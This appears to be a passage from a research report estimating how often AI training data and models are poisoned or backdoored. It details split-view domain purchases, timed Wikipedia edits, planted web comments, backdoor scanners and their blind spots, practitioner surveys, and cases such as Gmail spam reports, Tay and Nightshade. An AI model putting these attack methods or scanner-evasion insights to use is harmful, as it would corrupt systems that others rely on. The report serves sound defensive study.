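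Security vendors have a commercial reason to publicise threats. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, announced a survey in which most companies reported breaches of their AI, and promoted its own products in the same announcement. The finding may still be true, but a vendor would have less reason to advertise a survey that found hardly any attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or manipulated inputs by 2022. By the end of 2022, they had found no evidence of attacks on that scale.

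A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that incident counts depend on how often a system causes harm, how widely people use it and how likely anyone is to report a problem. Reports of poisoning could double because attacks doubled, or only because more journalists were looking for them.

Selective publication can distort the evidence even when the searches are careful. Academic researchers may not publish a search that found nothing because it seems uninteresting, while companies may announce clean results and conceal bad ones. Suppose 100 companies each checked one dataset, and only the 60 that found nothing reported their results. Applying the rule of three to those reports would suggest that fewer than 5% of datasets are poisoned, even though 40 of the 100 companies had found poison.

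## Measurements of web datasets and released models

Most researchers who have examined real datasets and models measured exposure, meaning how much an attacker could poison. A few tried to measure prevalence, meaning how much attackers have already poisoned. High exposure is only weak evidence of high prevalence, because attackers may not have poisoned the data they could.

### Buying part of a dataset

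Many image datasets are too large, or too risky under copyright and privacy law, to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original websites. Carlini and eight colleagues showed how to exploit this in the paper they presented in the 2023 talk. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the listed address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later downloader see different things at the same address.

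In 2022 they checked ten such datasets for expired domains that were for sale. The table lists five of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset and year of release | Pictures | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
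| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

An attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for a year. The same money usually buys control of a larger share of an older dataset, because more of its domains have expired. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

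An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, which are on the maintainer's list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a model that matches pictures with text on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The domains for each attack would have cost $1,000. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

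This kind of poison reaches only people who download the dataset after the purchase, so the researchers also measured how many people still did. They bought six domains listed in each dataset and, starting in August 2022, logged every request for a picture. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including some from each of the six, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. For CC3M, only 64 of 2,401 addresses met these criteria. Across all the datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, since the criteria exclude anyone who spread a download over several addresses. Their server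 returned an error message to every request, so nobody received a false picture.

### A search for earlier attacks

For years, anyone could have bought these domains, so the researchers looked for signs that somebody had. If an attacker had bought a domain, both its owner and its images should have changed since the dataset's release.

They began with CC3M, because they had the original pictures. One of the domains that hosted more than ten of them showed both traces. A speculator had bought it and answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to a file, turned up two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse and saved the pictures again in a different form. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after the speculator's purchase got advertisements in place of some pictures, and so false data. But the speculator apparently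 wanted to make money from visitors, not to change a model, so this wasn't data poisoning.

LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original pictures, only numerical summaries of what each one showed. Carlini and colleagues compared these summaries with pictures they downloaded in April and August 2022, and found that 175 million had changed by April and 183 million by August. The changed pictures came from more than 4 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

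A sample of that size could miss many malicious domains. If it included 3,000 domains chosen at random, and the inspection never missed an attack, the rule of three implies that up to 0.1% of all the domains, or about 4,200, could still be malicious. An attacker who needs only 1,000 pictures could manage with far fewer domains. Checking the 700 most altered domains was a sensible way to look for a careless attacker, but a careful one would avoid large, conspicuous domains.

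The search would also have missed some attacks on domains the researchers did inspect. A skilled attacker can alter a picture while leaving its numerical summary almost the same. Someone who broke into a website, or who had owned it all along, would not show up as a new owner. An attacker could also have restored the original pictures before the researchers downloaded them. The researchers searched only two of the ten datasets. Their result is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought a large part of CC3M and left poison there, but it is much weaker evidence for LAION-400M.

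After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the problem, six of the datasets began to include a hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, an option to discard any picture whose hash doesn't match.

Checking each downloaded picture against a hash stops split-view poisoning, but it also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Users who want as much data as possible therefore have a reason to leave the check off. A hash also can't help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer calculated it. Three large datasets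 that came out in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second attack in the paper, frontrunning, doesn't require the attacker to buy anything. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers train on snapshots of it, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month and doesn't correct afterwards. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism on the live site within minutes, but a false sentence that is online when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot.

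The attacker therefore has to know when the program will reach a particular article. The program copies articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes the time at which each snapshot begins. The expected time is

start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

If the last Wikipedia snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 9 a.m., the next snapshot will probably reach that article about nine hours after it begins. Carlini and colleagues found that most of these predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. They then used 18 months of Wikipedia's records to work out how long volunteers take to undo edits. About a third of the corrections took more than an hour.

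The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from these two measurements that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because the snapshot program finishes sooner and its timing is easier to predict. Wikipedia would block most people who tried this on a large scale, so these figures apply better to an attacker who changes a few articles.

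"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made that day. Volunteers would catch about 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

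The paper reports no search for past attacks of this kind, although Wikipedia's records would make one possible. An investigator could look for edits made shortly before the program reached an article and undone by volunteers shortly afterwards. Ordinary vandalism would sometimes fit this pattern by chance, so only an unusually large number of such edits would suggest frontrunning.

The damage a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot could do depends on how much of the training dataset comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied more than three-quarters of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. In the Dolma 3 dataset, it makes up 0.067% of the documents, and most of the rest come from the open web.

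### From web comments to training data

On the open web, an attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will keep. HALFLIFE, the method that Graf and colleagues published in July 2026, estimates the probability of inclusion at 0.13% for planted comments (3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%). The 5.5% is the share of pages that passed all the filters. Simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.

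The wording of the comment seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the rewritten comments weren't significantly more likely to survive. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of the page.

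The 3.4% is probably too high for a real campaign, because it counts every page where the researchers detected a comment section. In a larger tally of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker used only those pages, and they survived filtering at the same rate as the others, the chance would fall from 0.13% to 0.03%. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. Graf and colleagues did post real comments, but on a private copy of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings and no one trying to block them.

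Attackers have almost no chance of getting text into a web dataset by buying advertisements, however much they spend, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, but 93% were empty containers for a script to fill, and none held a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts, as some crawlers do. Most of the slots filled, but usually with a separate page inside a frame, which the crawler's text extraction can't read. About 6% contained readable text, but it was all either Google's own suggested links or stray pieces of code, not text written by an advertiser.

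### Whether the comments would change a model

Getting planted text into a dataset doesn't guarantee that it will affect the model. In Graf and colleagues' training tests, fine-tuning cut the largest model's shift towards the planted brands from 19 percentage points in the base model to under 3. A shift that small could be due to chance, because there were only 20 test pairs for each of three brand rivalries. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of its shift, 7.4 points out of 18.6.

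These figures come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Such text would look odd as a comment under a recipe, and a developer could easily filter it out. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels, so that the text read more like an ordinary comment, the base model shifted by about the same amount. After fine-tuning, the largest model showed no shift in the attacker's favour.

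Graf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that poisoning through comments is practical, partly because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. At a 0.13% chance per page, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take attempts on

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

They consider this well within the reach of automated posting. But the calculation treats a page with one short comment as equal to one of the poisoned documents in those experiments. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text is what matters, the attacker would need

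420,000 tokens ÷ 50 = 8,400 comments in the dataset

8,400 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 6.5 million pages

Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post a little over 200,000 comments, compared with about 6,300 if only the number of documents matters. Nobody has tested which assumption is closer to the truth. A professional spammer might be able to post even the larger number, but doing so would be much more likely to attract attention.

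The calculation also combines two kinds of poison. The 250 documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger, while the comments that passed the filters were fluent praise for a brand. The difference matters because some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65% of the brand claims survived, but only 1.2% of the gibberish and 6.7% of the triggers in another kind of backdoor did. The gibberish attack, which needs the fewest documents, is therefore the least likely to survive rewriting.

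The lowest dose tested for brand claims was 0.001% of the training data. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that was about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments of average length, and it shifted the base model by 11 points. A campaign would need to post about 260,000 comments if the necessary number of tokens stays constant as datasets grow, or about 5 million for a trillion-token dataset if it grows in proportion. In both cases, the attacker would still have to make the effect survive fine-tuning.

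### How scanners search a finished model

Developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, but many publish finished models that anyone can download and test. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years on a programme to find backdoors in such models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods the programme produced.

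Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the defender has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the planted behaviour. It did better in the programme's competitions as models grew, but it needs much more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

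Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, noticed that a model with a backdoor often memorises the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, lets it continue 510 times with different settings, and collects fragments that keep recurring in the output. It then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger:

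- the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question
- its answer becomes unusually predictable
- the answer differs sharply from the one it gives without the fragment

The scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers for longer and flags the model if any of them changes the model's answers enough. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

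The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

### Backdoors that scanners miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves. The other two were in models openly published as backdoored. All 47 entered through fine-tuning, so the tests don't show whether a model would also repeat poison mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Microsoft's plainer account of the same work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one of several defences.

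Memorisation can be weak even after fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. In their alternative, the defender takes a second model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

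This worked well for a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, because prompts on related subjects also stood out. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant prompts come at the top of the list, the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with an arbitrary string as its trigger, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a real defender couldn't check whether theirs did.

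Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*, a larger test with less encouraging results. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that calculate a likely trigger step by step found jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

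Testing candidate triggers one by one worked better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked every entry by how often it produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But a real defender wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't add it to the list. At about 150 prompts per candidate, testing the list takes 3.6 million replies per model, and testing every pair of those tokens would mean 576 million candidates.

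A high score also doesn't prove that a token is a trigger. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so its rank didn't distinguish it from them. In another, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that also measuring how each token affects the parts of the model responsible for refusals removed most of the false positives.

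Scanners may also depend on attackers behaving as researchers expect. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), existing detectors failed on backdoors trained either more or less intensively than usual.

### Scans of public collections

The exposure is large. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) cites about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face alone. Public sites also host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which are small files that change how an existing model behaves. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* notes that people often use these after only a quick check.

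Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware, files that run code when a user opens them, and other weaknesses in the file format, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). These checks can't detect a backdoor in a model's parameters, because it consists only of numbers. The researchers uploaded several models with a backdoor in the template that formats conversations, and the one whose results they published passed every check. They later removed all of the models.

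None of the scanner studies searched a public collection for unknown backdoors, so their detection rates can't be used to estimate prevalence. The closest thing to such a search is a scan of CC3M for unusual pictures, described in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). A picture of a birthday cake appeared to work as a trigger, both in the researchers' own model and in a published model that others had trained on a related dataset. The researchers concluded that the backdoor was unintentional.

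An attacker could exploit a shortcut that a model learned from its training data even if nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and found that they occur often. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A count of models with backdoors would therefore include accidents as well as attacks.

It would also include attacks that involved no poisoned data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in under six minutes by directly editing about 0.0002% of a model's parameters. Tanveer's scanner, tested on 22 models, flagged four of the five with backdoors and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A scanner like this can help an investigator decide what to examine first, but it can't show that a collection is mostly clean if it clears no models.

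False alarms would be a serious problem for a scan of a whole site. Suppose that 100 of the 1.7 million models on Hugging Face have a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of them, as Microsoft's did for fixed sentences, while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. It would flag 88 models correctly and about 17,000 wrongly, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. A scanner that also reports the suspected trigger makes alarms easier to check, since a person can test the trigger. They would still have to work out whether somebody had planted the behaviour, and whether they had done it through the training data.

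## Surveys of people who build and protect AI systems

Employees can see training data and internal incidents that outsiders can't, and an anonymous survey lets them report an attack without exposing their company. Two surveys that asked about incidents gave very different results. In the 2022 study by Grosse and colleagues, 1.4% of participants described a poisoning attack. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives a figure of 26%. IO, a company formerly called ISMS.online that sells software for managing security and compliance, produced that survey.

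| | Grosse and colleagues | Muncaster |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 139 people working with AI, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists | 3,001 information security managers |
| Location | At least 26 countries | UK and US |
| Question | Whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems | Which types of security incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months |
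| Result | 17.3% said yes, and 1.4% described poisoning | 26% reported data poisoning |

Attacks may have become more common between the two surveys, as more companies adopted AI. But Grosse and colleagues set no time limit, which should have raised their figure.

### From 24 reports to two poisoning attacks

In the 2022 study, 24 participants said that they had experienced a circumvention. Grosse and colleagues asked them to describe the most severe one, and two of the researchers sorted the written answers:

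- five described attacks on machine learning, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning
- six described data breaches
- four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency
- nine were blank or too vague to classify

Only one of the two participants who reported poisoning gave details. That participant said that a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The other wrote only of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". Two of the three evasion reports were about self-driving cars that misread images, and those participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

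Another participant described a new model that performed worse than the old one because one family of malware had become too common in the training data. The participant blamed a badly configured filter, not an attacker, but someone who saw only the model's results could easily have reported this as poisoning.

Two cases in a random sample of 139 would be consistent with a true share from about 0.2% to 5%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through personal contacts and online communities. About 35 participants were academics without industry experience, so the study may understate how often companies are attacked. Some of the nine unclear answers could also have been about poisoning. But even if all 24 participants had experienced poisoning, the share would be 17.3%, still well below IO's figure.

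Grosse and colleagues also included a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, but some said they were highly concerned about it. A similar item in a survey of incidents would show how many respondents report attacks that can't have happened.

### How much data outsiders can alter

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about the access an attacker would have. Only 6.6% said third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said they could not.

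An outsider can still alter public data before a company collects it, so the researchers asked participants how much of their training data came from public sources. About 30% used no public data, and another 20% used some but less than 10%. Another 18% either took more than half of their data from public sources or didn't know the share.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the attacks that researchers study. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review, the attacker was assumed to be able to alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. The assumed share was also 10% to 30% in 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, and none assumed more. Few participants took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, so Grosse and colleagues judged that these papers assumed the attacker could alter too much of the data. They recommended studying attacks that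 alter less than 10%.

The questionnaire may have made that middle range look rarer than it is. Its options jumped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a company at 20% had no correct answer to choose, and the researchers had to estimate the figure for the range. Their criticism holds anyway, because even if a company gets 20% of its data from public sources, one attacker can rarely alter all of it.

However, the criticism doesn't apply to the newer experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Also, 48.1% of the participants fine-tuned models that other organisations had trained. Those models could already be poisoned, so keeping outsiders away from their own data would not fully protect these participants.

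The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged about 50 and varied so widely that the researchers considered them too uninformative to analyse. They also asked about past attacks but didn't report the results in the paper.

### What the 26% could have known

The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and 1,001 in the US for IO in July and August 2025. It asked which types of "cybersecurity/information security incidents" their business had "experienced in the last 12 months, if any". About 780 respondents reported data poisoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, describes documented incidents as relatively few across AI security as a whole. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, but about 780 would be a very large number of secret cases for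 one year.

More respondents reported poisoning than ransomware (19%), although poisoning is much harder to notice. A company that only buys AI products usually can't inspect their training data.

Other surveys suggest that few companies are prepared to identify a poisoning attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, 71% of organisations in a 2026 survey had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident, and only 3% had mature procedures for one. IANS (2026), a research firm for security executives, reports that 29% of organisations had tested their AI systems by attacking them. These surveys covered different companies from IO's, but their results make it hard to believe that a quarter of IO's respondents had correctly identified a poisoning attack within a year.

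Respondents may also have understood "poisoning" differently. IO told journalists that it meant hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, but the published report doesn't define it next to the question. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) notes that experts use different terms depending on where the manipulation occurs. A security manager could reasonably have counted a prompt injection, false records in a company database or a chatbot that repeated a planted web page as poisoning.

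Some of the survey's other results are implausible. In the 2025 survey, 71% of respondents said their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year. In the 2024 survey, 0% reported no fine, which would mean that regulators had fined essentially every organisation in the sample. Many respondents either misunderstood the question or answered it carelessly, and they may have done the same with the question about poisoning.

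Managers can also miss real attacks, so a survey's results depend partly on who answers it. In a survey by the security company Thales, described in Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* (2026), 78% of chief executives and other top managers said they had never experienced a breach of systems on their own premises, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Like other security vendors, IO benefits when people worry about the risks it surveys. Its software helps companies meet ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and its chief executive recommended such standards when discussing the results, according to BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning*. An outside pollster collected the answers, so IO's interest in them doesn't imply that anyone made them up.

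### How false reports can produce a high figure

When poisoning is rare, the small share of firms that report it by mistake can outnumber those that report it correctly. Suppose 2% of firms had suffered poisoning attacks and all of them said so, while 20% of the rest said yes by mistake. In a survey of 1,000 firms, 20 would report real attacks and 196 would report attacks that never happened. The survey would put the poisoning rate at about 22%, and only about one in 11 positive answers would be correct.

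More generally, if p is the true share of poisoned firms, s is the share of those firms that say yes, and f is the share of other firms that say yes by mistake, then

reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the true share gives

p = (reported share − f) ÷ (s − f)

The table shows what IO's 26% would mean under different assumptions.

| Unpoisoned firms that say yes by mistake | True share if all poisoned firms say yes | True share if half of them say yes |
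|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 52% |
| 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 4% |

The same survey result could therefore occur whether poisoning is rare or very common. A larger sample wouldn't help much. With 3,001 respondents chosen at random, the margin of error would be only about 1.6 percentage points, but it wouldn't account for mistaken answers.

Nobody has measured how many answers in IO's survey were mistaken, but the 2022 study allows a rough comparison. Of the 134 participants who did not describe an attack on machine learning, ten (7%) said yes and then described something else, and nine more said yes but gave no usable description. If all 19 were mistaken, the rate would be 14%. The question in that study was broader, so some of these people may have answered it correctly, but they probably knew more about machine learning than the average security manager.

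### Surveys from 2026

Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) describes a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders by the consulting firm PwC. More than half of those asked about attacks that use AI put data poisoning among their top five worries, but the survey did not measure how many attacks had occurred.

Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) comes closer to measuring incidents. The IT services company surveyed 201 senior security leaders in the US and lists data poisoning among the threats with the highest incident rates. But its figures are hard to reconcile, because it reports that 83% of organisations had an AI-related security incident in the past 24 months, while 93% of leaders had experienced prompt injection, a type of AI-related attack. The 93% figure may include failed attempts, or cover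 only organisations that had an incident.

Censuswide also surveyed 501 US IT and security professionals for the email security company IRONSCALES, asking whether an AI agent or tool had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year. The results show how much the wording can matter, since 77% said yes but only 57% reported a confirmed case. The question wasn't about poisoning, which is usually harder to confirm than an agent's actions.

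IO repeated its survey in September 2026. The first results, in IO's *Business Confidence in Surviving a Major Cyber-Attack Plunges* (2026), include no new figure for poisoning, but 41% of respondents were very confident they could handle a major incident, down from 61% a year earlier. The new sample covered only seven industry groups, so some of the drop could be due to a change in who took part.

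### Why defences go unused

Companies could answer such surveys better if they checked their data and tested their models, but many do little of either. For *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people about the barriers to defending machine learning in industry. According to the summary of the study in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), one of the main problems was that people had little exposure to these attacks or to tools for dealing with them. Someone who has never seen a poisoning attack is less likely to ask for a defence or to recognise an attack.

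Kakkad and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They surveyed only 12 people, so this is weak evidence.

Some companies have practical reasons to go without defences. In the 2022 study, participants who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their data, and others doubted that anyone would attack them. But people with legitimate access can also poison data, like the labellers in the one case the study describes in detail. In the 2023 survey, 35.8% of participants needed results in real time, which could rule out slow defences such as having hundreds of models vote on each answer.

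Participants in the 2022 study who had experienced more circumventions also reported having more safeguards. They may have added safeguards after an attack, or the safeguards may have helped them notice attacks that other companies missed. Cognizant favours the second explanation for a similar result in its survey, where organisations with a chief information security officer in charge of security reported the most incidents. If that is right, a company without defences may see few attacks because it isn't looking for them, and then conclude that it doesn't need defences.

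## Documented and declared cases of poisoning

It is unclear what survey respondents meant by poisoning, so named cases are useful even though there are few. A complete account would identify who altered which data, what changed in the system and how people found out. Most public accounts lack at least one of these details, and some well-known cases don't involve training data.

### Spam filters

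Spam filters have the longest record, because they keep learning from mail that spammers write. Many filters of the early 2000s were Bayesian, meaning that they used word counts to estimate how likely a message was to be spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the estimate for a single word is

chance of spam = s ÷ (s + h)

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that does. Suppose "invoice" appears in 1% of spam and 9% of legitimate mail. The estimate is 10%, so the word counts in a message's favour. If spammers add it to their messages until it appears in 21% of spam, and the filter trains on those messages, the estimate rises to 70%. The filter then starts to suspect real invoices.

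People called this "Bayesian poisoning", and also used the name for padding a message with words to get it past a filter. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming tested two kinds of padding on POPFile, a filter he had written. With random words, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent 10,000 messages to one user, each with random words and a hidden remote image that showed whether the message had arrived. By training a second filter on the results, he found a small set of words that could get spam through. The method was impractical, and blocking remote images defeats it. It was evasion rather than data poisoning, because it exploited what POPFile had already learned.

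Another study that year did alter training data. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. But when Lowd and Meek tested padding in 2005, retraining the filter defeated every version of it they tried, even when the new training data contained padded messages.

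These were all researchers' tests. Evidence about real spammers came from Google, whose Gmail filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This was data poisoning, since the spammers supplied false labels to change what the filter learned. The public knows about it because a researcher at the company chose to describe it. Bursztein doesn't say how much extra spam reached people's inboxes, so the four cases can only be counted as attempts.

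Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data. Suppose a spammer controls 1,000 accounts and sends 500 false reports from each, while 400,000 honest users send two reports each. The false reports make up 38% of the total. If the filter counts at most five reports per account, their share falls to 0.6%, and no honest report is lost. The spammer would need 100,000 accounts to get back to 38%. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts have helped create a busy black market in them.

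He also recommends running a new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and testing it on a fixed set of messages before release. These checks work well for email because the provider sees new spam quickly and can retrain. Taylor and Fingal (2007), in *The War Against Spam*, had already called spam filtering a success story for machine learning.

Bursztein defines poisoning more broadly than this report does. He includes a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. Those ratings change the average score people see, but they are data poisoning only if a model trains on them.

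### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Many writers treat this as the classic case of poisoning. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris write that Twitter users poisoned Tay, and they blame Microsoft for letting the model update itself on live Twitter data without anyone approving the changes.

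How much of Tay's behaviour came from learning is disputed. Users could make Tay repeat a sentence by asking it to, which requires no change to the model. A chatbot can also pick up the tone of a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. To demonstrate poisoning, someone would have to ask copies of Tay from before and after the abuse the same neutral questions, and find that only the later copy gave racist answers. Outsiders can't do this without Microsoft's records. The case is therefore weak evidence that users changed what Tay had learned, though it is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot.

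### Nightshade

Artists who use Nightshade have no reason to hide it, since they want to deter companies from taking their pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, designed the tool to exploit the relatively few examples of each subject in a large image dataset. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dragon" appeared in only 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000. More than 92% of the nouns they checked appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions each. Someone who wants to spoil a model's pictures of dragons therefore has to counteract only a small part of the dataset.

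The simplest attack is to post pictures of cats with captions that mention dogs. Shan and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 such pairs could corrupt a model's concept of a dog, but anyone who looks at the pairs can see that the captions are wrong. Nightshade hides the mismatch between picture and caption. Image generators usually convert each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that summarises its contents. Nightshade makes small changes to the pixels of, say, a picture of a car until its features resemble those of a cow. People still see a car that matches its caption, but a model that trains on the picture learns to associate the word "car" with cow-like features. Calculating the changes requires access to an image generator, but a freely available one is enough.

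In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, 50 altered pictures were usually enough to make the model draw cows when asked for cars. The damage spread to related subjects, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". After about 250 attacks on different subjects, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

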